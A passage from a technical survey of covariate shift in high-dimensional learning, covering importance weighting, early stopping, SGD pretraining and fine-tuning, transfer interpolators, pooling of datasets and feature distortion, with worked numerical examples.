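### How a penalty or early stopping restores them

With a ridge penalty, the weighted solution is

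Xᵀ(XXᵀ + nτW⁻¹)⁻¹y.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) give the kernel version of this formula in *High-Dimensional Kernel Methods under Covariate Shift*. The weights appear only in the product nτW⁻¹, so they drop out of the formula when τ = 0. When τ is positive, sample i has penalty nτ/w_i, so the model fits samples with larger weights more closely.

In the running example, the minor directions add their built-in penalty s_k = 10 to every sample. Weighted ridge then approximates a regression on the major directions in which sample i has effective weight 1/(s_k + nτ/w_i). The table compares a sample of weight 4 with one of weight 0.25, a nominal ratio of 16. For each sample, the last two columns give the share of the residual from the major-direction fit that remains as training error.

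| Penalty τ | Effective weight ratio | Unfitted at weight 4 | Unfitted at weight 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.0001 | 1.04 | 0.2% | 4% |
| 0.01 | 4 | 20% | 80% |
| 1 | 15.4 | 96% | 99.8% |

The weights affect the model again only as it stops interpolating. Zhai and colleagues prove a general version of this for wide networks. If the weighted, penalised network's training error is below ε, its predictions differ from those of the unweighted, unpenalised network by at most order √ε.

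Early stopping works in a similar way, because gradient descent fits heavily weighted samples first. In *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), the stopping time (in effect, the step size times the number of steps) acts as 1/τ. In the example, stopping at time 100 (corresponding to τ = 0.01) leaves about 2% of the residual unfitted for samples with weight 4 and 78% for samples with weight 0.25.

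### What weights can and cannot repair

Even when weights change the fit, they may not improve it. Suppose the linear model is correct, every label has the same noise variance, and the true coefficients are random with mean zero and covariance B. The best estimate that is linear in the labels is then

BXᵀ(XBXᵀ + σ²I)⁻¹y,

whatever the target covariance. This estimate treats all samples alike. Knowledge about where the signal lies enters through B, which changes the penalty on directions rather than the weight on samples. Principal component regression is a crude version of this, since it rules out signal beyond the leading directions. If the signal is isotropic, the formula reduces to ordinary ridge regression with the penalty φσ²/‖β‖², and no unequal weights can lower its expected target error.

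Reweighting also cannot recover signal in directions outside the span of the training inputs, because weighted ridge coefficients, like unweighted ones, lie in that span. A concentrated shift toward a minor direction with unlearned signal is therefore as harmful as it would be without reweighting.

Density-ratio weights can even make a penalised fit worse. For Gaussian inputs and the isotropic target in the running example, the log-weights have a standard deviation of about 700. One of the 1,000 samples will typically far outweigh all the others combined, so the others have virtually no effect on weighted ridge with almost any positive penalty. With ‖β‖² = σ² = 1, weighted ridge then has an excess risk of about 1, no better than always predicting zero, while unweighted ridge with the best penalty reaches about 0.15.

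Weighting is more useful for kernel methods when the density ratio is unbounded or the model is misspecified. *Spectral Algorithms under Covariate Shift* (2025) studies a family of methods that includes kernel ridge regression. Without weights, these methods achieve the best possible worst-case rate when the density ratio is bounded. When it is unbounded, they can fall short of that rate, but a weighted version achieves it. *High-Dimensional Importance-Weighted Information Criteria* (2025) reports a similar result for variable selection in high-dimensional regression. Weighted selection targets the optimal rate for misspecified models, but an unweighted criterion is enough if the full model is correct and the shift is moderate.

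Chen and colleagues bound the error of weighted kernel ridge regression when sample size and dimension grow in proportion. If the density ratio is bounded and the true function has bounded norm in the kernel's function space, a penalty of order n^(−1/2) gives a squared bias of at most order n^(−1/2). Near interpolation, their bias bound contains a term of constant order that no choice of weights can reduce. They also conclude that weighting can lower the variance, but their illustration divides all the weights by the same large constant, which is equivalent to increasing the ridge penalty. Their simulations, with 500 dimensions and 100 to 2,000 samples, compare the weighted estimator with its theoretical bounds rather than with an unweighted estimator, so they don't show that the weights helped.

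In practice, the weights must also be estimated. *High-Dimensional Nonsparse Regression under Covariate Shift via Importance-Weighted Partial Least Squares* (2026) shows that estimating them adds error from both the source and target samples. The weights can be simplified by computing them from a lower-dimensional representation of the inputs. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) proves that this can lower the expected target error in large samples when the number of parameters is fixed and the representation retains the relevant information.

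### Deep classifiers

Byrd and Lipton drew attention to the problem in deep learning. They trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, with 5,000 images per class and class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the class weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs, but after 1,000 epochs there was no clear relation. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on a test image, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random seed, although the first figure uses majority votes over nine seeds, which makes agreement more likely. The class weights still had little effect when 5% of the training labels were wrong. A squared-length penalty restored some of their influence, but dropout, which randomly switches off hidden units during training, did not.

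The effect of the weights can take a long time to fade. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned the language model BERT, the more extreme weights took over 100 epochs to lose their influence, whereas practitioners usually stop after three or four. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, studied this early phase on four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 training images and two with 10. An unweighted network separated the large classes by step 40 but the small ones only at step 183. A weighted network separated all four by about step 70.

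Classification needs a separate explanation because the logistic loss never reaches zero. Once a linear classifier separates the training data, gradient descent keeps enlarging its coefficients, and their direction approaches that of the maximum-margin classifier, which maximises the distance to the nearest training point. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) analyses how weighting the training examples affects this process. The limiting direction does not depend on the weights. For a large margin m, the loss is close to e^(−m), so a weight of 256 has the same effect as reducing the margin by ln 256, or about 5.5, which becomes negligible as the margins grow.

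Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, replace the loss's exponential tail with a polynomial one, such as 1/m. The limiting direction then minimises the sum of w_i/m_i, where w_i is a sample's weight and m_i its margin, so the weights still affect the classifier after it fits every label. In very high dimensions, where samples are nearly orthogonal, each sample's influence on this direction is proportional to the cube root of its weight. If one class has ten times as many samples as the other, balancing the classes requires giving each minority sample 1,000 times the weight of a majority sample, not 10 times. In their two-cluster model, the test error can go to zero with such weights, while the maximum-margin classifier has an error of at least 1/8 if the imbalance is severe enough.

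They tested the loss on an imbalanced version of the cat and dog task and on CelebA, a set of face photographs in which hair colour correlates with gender. The table gives average accuracy on balanced test sets. "Strong weights" are the usual weights raised to the power 1.5 for CIFAR-10 and 2 for CelebA.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, no weights | 60.5% | 79.6% |
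| Cross-entropy, usual weights | 57.8% | 79.3% |
| Cross-entropy, strong weights | 57.4% | 78.7% |
| Polynomial tail, no weights | 56.4% | 78.5% |
| Polynomial tail, usual weights | 60.4% | 80.7% |
| Polynomial tail, strong weights | 63.0% | 82.7% |
| Cross-entropy, usual weights, stopped early | 62.5% | 84.9% |

Weights improve accuracy with the polynomial loss, but with cross-entropy they help only if training stops early. Early stopping with ordinary cross-entropy nearly matches the best interpolating network in the table on CIFAR-10 and beats it on CelebA, so the polynomial loss is mainly useful to someone who needs to fit the training data exactly. These experiments change the proportions of classes or groups, which can also change the probability of a label given the input, so they don't test pure covariate shift.

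The new loss has no counterpart in regression, where finite coefficients can fit the data exactly. The span argument holds for any differentiable loss of the residuals, so changing the loss does not change which exact fit gradient descent from zero reaches.

Discarding samples does change an interpolator. On CelebA, Wang and colleagues found that models trained with cross-entropy reached 43% accuracy on the worst group, with or without the usual weights. Training on a subset with equal group sizes raised this to 72%, although with a standard error of almost 9 points.

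## Pretraining on source data and fine-tuning by stochastic gradient descent

Reweighting uses unlabelled target inputs. If some labelled target samples are also available, one can train on the source data first and then continue on the target data. *The Power and Limitation of Pretraining-Finetuning for Linear Regression under Covariate Shift* (Wu, Zou et al., 2022) analyses this procedure when both stages use stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

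Training starts with all coefficients at zero and goes once through M source samples, then once through N target samples. (In the sections on random features, N was the number of hidden units.) For each sample it makes the update

b ← b + η(y − xᵀb)x.

The step size η starts at η_S in pretraining and at η_T in fine-tuning. Within each stage it halves at regular intervals, about log M times in pretraining and log N times in fine-tuning, with logarithms to base 2. (The schedule printed in the paper halves the step after every log M samples. That would stop the learning almost at once, and it doesn't match the theorems.)

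### One pass does not interpolate

Each update on a sample (x, y) moves the model's prediction at x toward y by a fraction η‖x‖² of the gap between them, where η is the step size. The theorems require η to be below 1/(4α tr Σ), where α is at least 1 and measures how heavy the tails of the inputs are. For Gaussian inputs α is 3, so an update closes less than a twelfth of the gap on average. Training uses each sample only once. The model therefore doesn't fit its training labels exactly, even when the dimension is far larger than the number of samples.

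Label noise still enters the coefficients, but much less of it. If the covariances share their axes, the variance after pretraining alone is at most a constant times

σ² [ (1/M_eff) Σ_learned μ_i/λ_i + M_eff η_S² Σ_unlearned λ_i μ_i ].

Here λ_i and μ_i are again the source and target variances along axis i, and M_eff = M/log M is the number of samples between two halvings of the step size. This is the bound of Mallinar and colleagues for the interpolator, with the initial step size η_S in place of 1/s_k, where s_k is the total variance of the minor directions. Unlike s_k, η_S can be tuned, although the limit on η_S keeps it below 1/(4s_k). SGD also does not need a large effective rank, because it does not have to fit all the noise.

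In the running example with a million weak directions, Gaussian source inputs limit the step size to η_S = 1/240. After 1,000 samples, label noise adds about 0.03σ² to SGD's excess risk on the target with variance 1 in every direction, compared with 100σ² for the interpolator, but SGD has learned only about 57% of each major coefficient. With ‖β‖² = σ² = 1, SGD's excess risk is about 0.24 on that target and about 0.20 on the source, while the interpolator's excess risk on the source is 0.011.

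### Learned and unlearned directions

On average, each pretraining step multiplies the coefficient error along source axis i by 1 − ηλ_i. The step sizes add up to about 2η_S M_eff, so the fraction of the signal still missing after pretraining is about

q_i = exp(−2η_S M_eff λ_i).

Pretraining has learned a direction if λ_i is at least 1/(η_S M_eff). Doubling either the step size or the effective sample size halves this threshold. In a learned direction, the squared coefficient error from noise is about σ²/(M_eff λ_i), which doesn't depend on the step size. In an unlearned direction, it is about σ²M_eff η_S²λ_i, so doubling the step size quadruples it, while doubling the effective sample size only doubles it.

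Fine-tuning works the same way with the target variances μ_i. It learns directions with μ_i of at least 1/(η_T N_eff), where N_eff = N/log N, and leaves a fraction p_i = exp(−2η_T N_eff μ_i) of the error remaining in direction i after pretraining.

The upper bound of Wu and colleagues on the variance after both stages is a constant times

σ² (D_S/M_eff + D_T/N_eff),

with two effective dimensions. For covariances that share their axes, these are

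D_S = Σ_learned p_i² μ_i/λ_i + (η_S M_eff)² Σ_unlearned p_i² μ_i λ_i,

D_T = (number of directions fine-tuning learns) + (η_T N_eff)² × (sum of μ_i² over the rest).

In D_S, "learned" means learned during pretraining. D_S depends on both the source and target spectra, while D_T depends only on the target and is what one would get by training on target data from scratch. A direction with a large ratio μ_i/λ_i can dominate the error after pretraining alone. But high target variance also makes p_i small, so fine-tuning removes pretraining errors fastest where they add most to the target error. After fine-tuning, pretraining noise has weight p_i²μ_i, which can't exceed about 0.09/(η_T N_eff) in any direction.

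This protection fails when the target spreads its variance over very many directions. The isotropic target in the running example has a total variance of a million, so η_T must stay below 1/12,000,000. Fine-tuning therefore learns nothing until N_eff passes twelve million.

The main bias term is the sum of μ_i p_i² q_i² β_i², the signal that neither stage learned. In the other bias terms, unlearned signal again acts like extra label noise. These terms multiply D_S/M_eff and D_T/N_eff by the variance of that signal, so they change the bound only by a constant factor when that variance is at most comparable to σ². The theorem also covers rotated targets, with a matrix trace replacing the sums in D_S.

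A lower bound shows that little of this is an artefact of the proof. It assumes Gaussian label noise independent of the inputs, M_eff and N_eff of at least 10, and a lower limit on the inputs' fourth moments that Gaussian inputs meet. Under these assumptions, the variance terms of the upper and lower bounds match up to a constant factor. The bias terms also match if the source and target covariances have the same eigenvectors and neither the source signal nor the part of the target signal that pretraining leaves unlearned is much stronger than the noise. The constants in the proofs of the two variance bounds differ by a factor of more than 3,000, so the theory gives reliable rates but can't be used to predict whether fine-tuning halves the error in a given case.

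### How much source data replaces N target samples

Wu and colleagues compare pretraining alone with SGD on N target samples, each with its best step size, for covariances that share their axes. Let Q be the largest ratio μ_i/λ_i among the directions that target-only training learns. Pretraining does as well, up to a constant and a factor that depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, once

M_eff ≥ 4Q N_eff² / (α D_T).

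On the order of N² source samples are therefore enough whenever Q and the signal-to-noise ratio are bounded. The source must vary about as much as the target along the target's strong directions, but its variance along the weak directions is unrestricted.

The square comes from shrinking the step size. Whether or not pretraining learns a direction, noise in that direction adds at most about σ²η_S μ_i to the target error, so the total is at most σ²η_S tr Σ_T. The proof sets η_S to D_T/(N_eff tr Σ_T), which reduces this bound to the target-only level of σ²D_T/N_eff. If D_T is of constant order, the step is about N times smaller than in target-only training, so covering the same distance takes about N times as many samples.

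N² source samples are sufficient but often more than necessary. If source and target are identical, N source samples are enough. If the target variances fall like i⁻² and the target-only step size is of constant order, D_T grows like √N and the requirement drops to order N^1.5.

Pretraining can also require many source samples before it noticeably reduces the target error. Liu and colleagues construct a source whose i-th direction has variance i⁻ᵃ and a target that weights the first d₀ directions equally. SGD learns the directions from highest source variance to lowest, so the target error hardly falls until SGD has learned the first d₀, which takes about d₀^(a+1) samples. With a = 2 and d₀ = 100, that is about a million samples, during which the source error falls steadily. If one assumes only that ‖β‖ is at most 1, no method that uses source data alone can improve on SGD's worst-case error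 on this target by more than logarithmic factors.

### What a little target data adds

With fine-tuning, the ratio μ_i/λ_i no longer matters in the target's strongest directions, because fine-tuning learns these by itself. Write N* for the effective number of target samples that pretraining and fine-tuning together are meant to match. The source then has to cover only the directions with target variance below

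N* ln(N*) tr Σ_T / (N_eff D_T).

As N_eff grows, this limit falls, Q covers fewer directions, and the required amount of source data can shrink. Wu and colleagues describe the saving as at least a constant factor. But the saving doesn't start with the first target sample. With N* = 10,000, D_T = 100 and a total target variance of 1, the limit stays above every target variance until N_eff reaches about 920, or 9% of N*.

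The saving can be much larger than a constant when source and target data are informative about different directions. In the paper's example, the noise variance is 1 and only two coefficients are non-zero. The table gives the variances in terms of the desired excess risk ε, along with their values at ε = 0.0001.

| Direction | True coefficient | Source variance | Target variance |
|---|---|---|---|
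| First | 1 | ε² = 0.00000001 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 1 | √ε = 0.01 |
| 199 others | 0 | 0 | √ε = 0.01 |

- **Source data alone.** The first direction hardly varies, so SGD needs at least order ε⁻² samples to learn its coefficient, or 100 million.
- **Target data alone.** Missing the second coefficient would cost 0.01, a hundred times the desired risk, so SGD has to learn it. But the target inputs give no sign that this direction differs from the 199 others, so SGD learns them all and picks up noise in each. Getting about 200/N below ε takes order ε⁻¹·⁵ samples, or a million.
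- **Both.** Pretraining with a step size of order 1 learns the second coefficient from about ε⁻¹ samples and puts no noise in the 199 others, where the source has no variance. Fine-tuning with a step size of order ε then learns the first coefficient. At that step size, the weak directions barely move.

Using both stages requires order ε⁻¹ samples in each, up to logarithmic factors. The proof uses ε⁻¹ ln(ε⁻²) effective target samples, about 184,000 here, so the logarithm reduces the saving over target data alone from a hundredfold to roughly fivefold at this ε, ignoring constants. The saving grows as ε shrinks.

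### Simulations with reversed spectra

Wu and colleagues simulated 200-dimensional problems in which the i-th variance was i^(−1.5) for the target and i⁻² for the source. They then reversed the order of the first k source variances. The first k true coefficients were 1, and the later ones fell like 1/i. Fine-tuning started from a model pretrained on 5,000 source samples. The researchers tuned every step size and averaged the results over 20 runs.

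| k | Source variance along the strongest target axis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.04 | Pretraining alone matches target-only training |
| 10 | 0.01 | Pretraining alone falls well short, but a few target samples close the gap |
| 20 | 0.0025 | Fine-tuning needs nearly as many target samples as training from scratch |

The learning threshold explains this pattern. At a step size of 0.25, for instance, 5,000 samples are enough to learn directions with variance above about 0.01. The strongest target axis is above the threshold when k = 5, at the threshold when k = 10, and below it when k = 20.

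However, these problems have 200 dimensions and thousands of samples, so they are not overparameterized. The simulations test how well the two covariances must match, but not the claim that one pass keeps noise out of a very large number of weak directions.

### Repeated passes

Practitioners often make several passes over their data, which can help when there is no covariate shift. *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse* (Lin, Wu and Bartlett, 2025) studies linear regression where axis i has input variance i⁻ᵃ and the signal along it contributes i⁻ᵇ to the label variance, with a > b > 1. For a large enough model trained on n samples, reused samples work like fresh ones for up to about n^(a/b) steps. The excess risk then falls like n^(−(b−1)/b) instead of the one-pass rate n^(−(b−1)/a). With a = 2 and b = 1.5, the exponent improves from 1/4 to 1/3, and 10,000 samples are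 worth reusing for about 21 passes.

Extra passes lower the learning threshold but provide no new samples to average out the noise. Under covariate shift, each newly learned weak direction adds noise in proportion to μ_i/λ_i, so the best number of passes depends on the target distribution. In the limit of many passes with small steps, training reaches the minimum-norm interpolator, which fits all the label noise. According to *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (2025), without covariate shift, early-stopped gradient descent is never worse than ridge regression by more than a constant factor, but on some problems its excess risk is polynomially larger than that of one-pass SGD. *Two-Point Deterministic Equivalence for Stochastic Gradient Dynamics in Linear Models* (2025) derives formulas for the test error during SGD training under covariate shift.

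### When two datasets improve the rate

The example with reversed strengths was built by hand. In *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ask how often combining datasets improves the rate itself. They assume that the source and target have the same axes and true coefficients, with variances i⁻ᵃ for the source and i⁻ᵇ for the target. They then find the lowest worst-case error that any method using both datasets can achieve. Combining the datasets improves the exponent only if b − a is above 1 and the source dataset is smaller than the target dataset, but not too small.

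The improved rate comes from splitting the coefficients between the target and source data. Estimating the first m coefficients from the N target samples gives an error of about m/N. Estimating the rest from the M source samples adds an error of μ_i/(λ_i M) = i^(−δ)/M for each coefficient, where δ = b − a. For δ > 1, these add up to about m^(1−δ)/M. The target and source errors are equal at m = (N/M)^(1/δ). With a = 2, b = 6 and M = N^0.75, the combined error falls like N^(−0.94). In a simulated case with these spectra, the exponent is 0.88 with target data alone and 0.75 with source data alone.

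Shabanzadeh, Wu and Mondelli (2026), in *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning*, prove that ridge regression on the source followed by one pass of SGD on the target reaches the same exponent, up to logarithmic factors. SGD therefore needs only the pretrained coefficients from the source stage, not the source data. The best source penalty does not depend on the target, so one pretrained model can be used for many targets.

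That penalty is also very small. In the convention used for τ here, it is of order M⁻ᵃ, the same order as the built-in penalty of the minimum-norm interpolator on this spectrum. In their formulas, a still smaller penalty gives the same exponent, so pretraining can come close to fitting the source labels exactly. Interpolation with such a spectrum is only tempered on the source. It does little harm on the target because the target variances fall much faster than the source variances, which leaves most of the fitted noise in directions where the target hardly varies. This argument fails for a target with δ below 1.

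Shabanzadeh and colleagues also pretrained the language model GPT-2 small on educational web text and fine-tuned it on Python code. Over part of the range of dataset sizes, the fine-tuned model's loss fell faster when the source and target datasets grew together than when only one of them grew. This advantage was clearer with one pass over the target data than with several, so the amount of optimisation on the target data matters outside linear models too.

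Buna, Liu and Rebeschini (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Pretrain-Fine-tune in Ridge Gradient Descent*, study when to switch from pretraining to fine-tuning if the limit is computation rather than the number of samples. Both stages run full gradient descent on fixed datasets. The slowest direction that matters in each stage determines the best split. If each step takes the same computation in both stages, and the error in that direction shrinks by 0.1% per step in pretraining and 0.3% in fine-tuning, about three quarters of a large budget should go to pretraining. They judge a split by how closely the change in coefficients during fine-tuning matches the change between the two fully trained ridge solutions, not by error on new target data.

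### Changed coefficients and long sequences of tasks

The order of training matters more if the source labels follow different coefficients. Li and Zou (2026) isolate this case in *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* by giving both datasets the same input distribution. If a fixed share p of the training samples has the wrong coefficients and SGD sees all samples in random order, the excess risk has a floor of order p² times the variance of the difference in predictions. With p = 0.1 and a variance of 1, the floor is about 0.01. Training on the wrong samples first and then the right ones removes the floor, because the second stage keeps shrinking the error left by the first. Pure covariate shift produces no such floor, whether the samples are mixed or the source samples come first.

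Continual learning extends the two stages to a long sequence of tasks. In continual linear regression, each task has its own inputs, all tasks share one coefficient vector, and training fits each task exactly before moving to the next. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (2025) shows that this procedure is equivalent to SGD that takes one step per task with a particular large step size. It also derives dimension-independent bounds on forgetting, which is the average loss on earlier tasks after training on the latest one. For tasks in random order, *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2026) proves that forgetting falls at least as fast as 1/k after k tasks. Both results require that a single coefficient vector can fit all the labels without error. When labels are noisy, fitting a new task exactly also fits the noise in its labels.

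## Fitting target data exactly from a pretrained starting point

A single pass of SGD over the target samples does not fit their labels exactly. If training continues until it does, the starting point determines which solution the model reaches. Gradient steps change the coefficients only within the span of the target inputs, so gradient descent from pretrained coefficients β̂_S ends at the exact fit closest to β̂_S. When it starts from zero, this is the minimum-norm interpolator.

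Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, analyse this fit when β̂_S is itself the minimum-norm interpolator of M source samples. With N target samples, their "transfer" interpolator is

β̂ = β̂_T + (I − H)β̂_S,

where β̂_T is the minimum-norm interpolator of the target data alone and H projects onto the span of the target inputs. Within that span, the result is the same as without pretraining. Outside it, the target-only interpolator has coefficients of zero, while the transfer interpolator keeps the pretrained values.

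Subtracting the true target coefficients β gives

β̂ − β = (I − H)(β̂_S − β) + noise from the N target labels.

Exact fitting thus removes the pretrained model's error within the span and puts target label noise in its place.

### Lower bias, higher variance

The target-only interpolator contains the same target noise but none of the signal outside the span of the target inputs. The transfer interpolator recovers part of that signal from the source data, but it also picks up noise from the source labels. Its variance is therefore always higher, and it does better only if it reduces bias by more than it increases variance.

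Kim and colleagues compute the trade-off exactly for Gaussian inputs with variance 1 in every direction, in both source and target. The source may have different coefficients β_S, which goes beyond covariate shift. If all labels have noise variance σ², their theorem gives the pretrained model an expected excess risk on the target of

E_S = (1 − M/d)‖β‖² + (M/d)‖β_S − β‖² + σ²M/(d − M − 1),

and the transfer interpolator one of

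(1 − N/d) E_S + σ²N/(d − N − 1).

For the target-only interpolator, ‖β‖² replaces E_S. Pretraining therefore helps exactly when the pretrained model predicts the target better than always predicting zero would. The number of target samples affects how much pretraining helps or hurts, but not whether it helps.

When d = 1,000, N = 100, M = 500, ‖β‖² = 1, ‖β_S − β‖² = 0.2 and σ² = 0.1, the target-only interpolator has a bias of 0.90 and a variance of 0.01, for a risk of about 0.91. Transfer lowers the bias to 0.54 and raises the variance to 0.10, for a risk of about 0.64. The pretrained model alone has a risk of 0.70, so fitting the target data exactly improves on it slightly.

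More source data reduces the risk only up to a point. In this example, the risk is lowest, at 0.61, when M is about 646. From M = 874 onwards, the risk is higher with pretraining than without it, because the source interpolator is approaching its double-descent peak at M = d.

### What exact fitting repairs under covariate shift

The formula (1 − N/d)E_S + σ²N/(d − N − 1) holds for any pretrained coefficients when the target inputs are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction. It therefore applies to the isotropic target in the running example with a million weak directions, where fitted noise adds about 100σ² to the pretrained model's error. Fitting 1,000 target samples exactly removes only a thousandth of that error, because the samples span a thousandth of the dimensions.

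A concentrated shift is much easier to correct. Suppose the variance of one minor direction rises to 1 in the target distribution, and pretraining missed that direction's true coefficient of 1. With σ² = 1, fitting just 100 target samples exactly reduces the error from about 1 to about 0.1. Most of the remaining error comes from noise in the target labels, which the fit also uses to re-estimate the ten major coefficients that pretraining had already learned from 1,000 labels. A target-only interpolator would do almost as well here.

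Kim and colleagues prove that, because of this noise, the transfer interpolator's risk is at least of order σ²(k/N + N/R_k), where k and R_k describe the target covariance. This is the variance of the target-only interpolator, and pretraining cannot reduce it.

Their upper bounds cover sources and targets that each satisfy the effective-rank conditions, with any rotation between them. They also require ‖Σ_T Σ_S⁻¹‖ to stay below a constant C. If the covariances share their axes, C bounds the ratio of target to source variance in every direction, which rules out the isotropic target above. Under pure covariate shift, the bias is at most of order

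C‖Σ_S‖ ‖β‖² (√(r_0/M) + r_0/M),

where r_0 is the source's effective rank for a cutoff of zero. (This leaves out a term for the confidence level.) The corresponding bound for the target-only interpolator contains N and the target's r_0 instead, so a large source sample can make up for a small target sample.

The bound on the added variance is much less informative because it divides by the smallest source eigenvalue. In the running example with no shift, 1,000 source samples, and 100 target samples, the bound is roughly 700σ² before constants, while the earlier approximations put the added variance near 0.001σ². Kim and colleagues acknowledge that dividing by this eigenvalue may make the bound loose, and note that the variance fell quickly with dimension in their simulations.

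### Free-lunch shifts

Some covariate shifts make transfer work better than it would with identical distributions. Kim and colleagues call them "free-lunch" shifts. Every source eigenvalue must be α times the corresponding target eigenvalue, for a single α above 1. There are then two cases:

- If all the eigenvectors agree, so that Σ_S = αΣ_T, the bias is exactly the same as without a shift, and the variance added by the source is exactly 1/α as large.
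- If only the leading eigenvectors agree, the upper bound on the added variance still falls by a factor of α, while the bound on the bias changes by at most a constant factor that doesn't depend on α. The target covariance determines how many eigenvectors must agree. With a few strong directions and many weak ones, it is the number of strong directions.

In the second case, the k leading eigenvectors need not agree perfectly, but they can differ only by an amount of order λ_{k+1}/λ_1, which is 0.00001 in the running example.

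The benefit comes from less effective label noise in the source data. Dividing the source inputs and labels by √α gives the inputs the target's covariance and reduces the label noise variance to σ²/α, without changing the fitted coefficients. With α = 4 in the 1,000-dimensional example, the variance added by the source falls from 0.090 to 0.023, and the risk falls from 0.64 to 0.57. The best number of source samples rises from 646 to about 822.

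### Pooling both datasets

One could instead fit the source and target samples together. Song, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization error of min-norm interpolators in transfer learning*, study the minimum-norm interpolator of the combined data. Weighting the two datasets differently doesn't change this interpolator, for the same reason that importance weights don't affect exact fits.

For isotropic inputs, its risk on the target tends to

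(1 − n/d)‖β‖² + [M(d − M)/(d(d − n))] ‖β_S − β‖² + σ²n/(d − n),

where n = M + N. The table compares it with the other methods in the example. The target-only risk is 0.91 throughout.

| Source samples M | Source alone | Transfer | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 500 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 650 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 800 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 1.32 |

Pooling reaches its double-descent peak at M + N = d, while transfer fits the two datasets separately and peaks later. A difference in coefficients also raises the risk of pooling more than that of transfer, because one coefficient vector must fit both sets of labels exactly even where they conflict. At M = 500, this difference adds 0.625‖β_S − β‖² to the risk of pooling and 0.45‖β_S − β‖² to that of transfer. If the coefficients are the same, both methods have a risk of about 0.55, and pooling does slightly better when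 there is less noise.

Song and colleagues derive the exact conditions under which pooling beats using the target data alone. For pooling to help at M = 500, the squared difference in coefficients must be below about 0.58, compared with about 0.80 for transfer. If ‖β‖²/σ² is below about 2.8, pooling hurts even when the two distributions are identical, because the extra samples move the fit closer to the peak. In simulations with 600 dimensions, the point at which pooling began to help closely matched the theory. For isotropic inputs, Song and colleagues also give a procedure that estimates from the data whether to pool.

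Their results on covariate shift assume that both covariances have the same eigenvectors. In one case, the target has variance 1 in every direction, while half of the source directions have variance κ and the other half 1/κ. They prove that a larger κ lowers the pooled risk when M is below d/2 and raises it when M is above d/2. With few samples, the model can fit the label noise using small coefficients on the strong source directions. With more samples than strong directions, it must also use the weak ones, which requires large coefficients.

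For d = 1,000, N = 100 and κ = 10, the limiting equations give the following variances:

- At M = 200, the variance falls from 0.43σ² without a shift to 0.22σ².
- At M = 800, it rises from 9σ² to about 32σ².

However, κ = 10 also raises the average source variance from 1 to about 5. With the source inputs rescaled to an average variance of 1, the variance at M = 200 is 0.52σ², which is higher than without a shift. The apparent benefit of uneven source variances therefore comes from their larger scale, as in the free-lunch case.

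The result also requires a signal with no preferred direction. The simulations meet this condition, but the proposition omits it. If the signal lies only in the weak source directions, raising κ increases the bias, and the risk can rise even when M is small.

### Choosing among several sources

With several sources, some may help and others may hurt. Kim and colleagues choose among them by cross-validation on the target data:

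1. Split the target samples into five equal parts.
2. For each source, fit the transfer interpolator to four parts and measure its squared error on the fifth. Repeat this for each part and average the errors.
3. Do the same for the target-only interpolator.
4. Keep every source whose average error is at most a small threshold above the target-only error.
5. Refit the transfer interpolators for these sources on all the target data and average them, with weights inversely proportional to their cross-validation errors.

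Because the weights sum to one, the average still fits every target label exactly. Averaging can reduce the noise from the separate sources, but not the target label noise, which is the same in every fit. Kim and colleagues leave open whether the procedure reliably identifies the helpful sources.

The tests used 25 target samples, three sources of 75 samples each, and 300 to 1,000 dimensions, with results averaged over 50 runs. When the sources differed from the target only in their coefficients, each transfer interpolator beat the target-only one, even when the squared difference in coefficients was 0.6 times the squared signal length. The weighted average did better still, while pooling all the data did very badly.

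In a second test, the source covariances had different eigenvalues and arbitrarily rotated eigenvectors. One source made the predictions worse, but the selection step removed it, and the average again beat every competitor. The squared signal length in these tests was 500 times the noise variance, so they give little evidence of how the method performs with very noisy labels.

Kim and colleagues also ran isotropic tests in which the squared signal length was only ten times the noise variance. Pooling and the SGD method of Wu and colleagues beat the target-only interpolator once the dimension was large enough, but both did much worse than transfer from a source of the best size. When source and target had the same distribution, pooling could outperform transfer.

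### When fine-tuning changes the features

In a linear model, fine-tuning leaves predictions unchanged in directions orthogonal to the new inputs, but this does not hold for a model with two layers. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) studies a model that predicts vᵀBx, where the matrix B turns d inputs into k features and the last layer v combines them. B starts at its pretrained value, and v starts at zero or at random values. The fine-tuning data have no label noise and span only part of the input space, while the test inputs also vary outside that part.

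Gradient descent changes B only along the fine-tuning inputs, but it simultaneously changes v, which affects predictions in every direction. The final v is fitted to the altered features along the fine-tuning data, so it no longer suits the features elsewhere, which haven't changed. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

For example, suppose the true relation is y = x₁ + x₂ and pretraining provides the perfect single feature (x₁ + x₂)/√2. The fine-tuning inputs vary only along x₁, and v starts at zero. Training only v gives v = √2, which makes both coefficients exactly 1. If both layers train together in very small steps, v² minus the squared length of B stays constant. The weight on x₁ within the feature grows from 0.71 to 1.13, while v reaches only 0.88. The fine-tuned model predicts x₁ + 0.62x₂, which fits the fine-tuning data perfectly but has an error of 0.14 when x₂ has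 variance 1.

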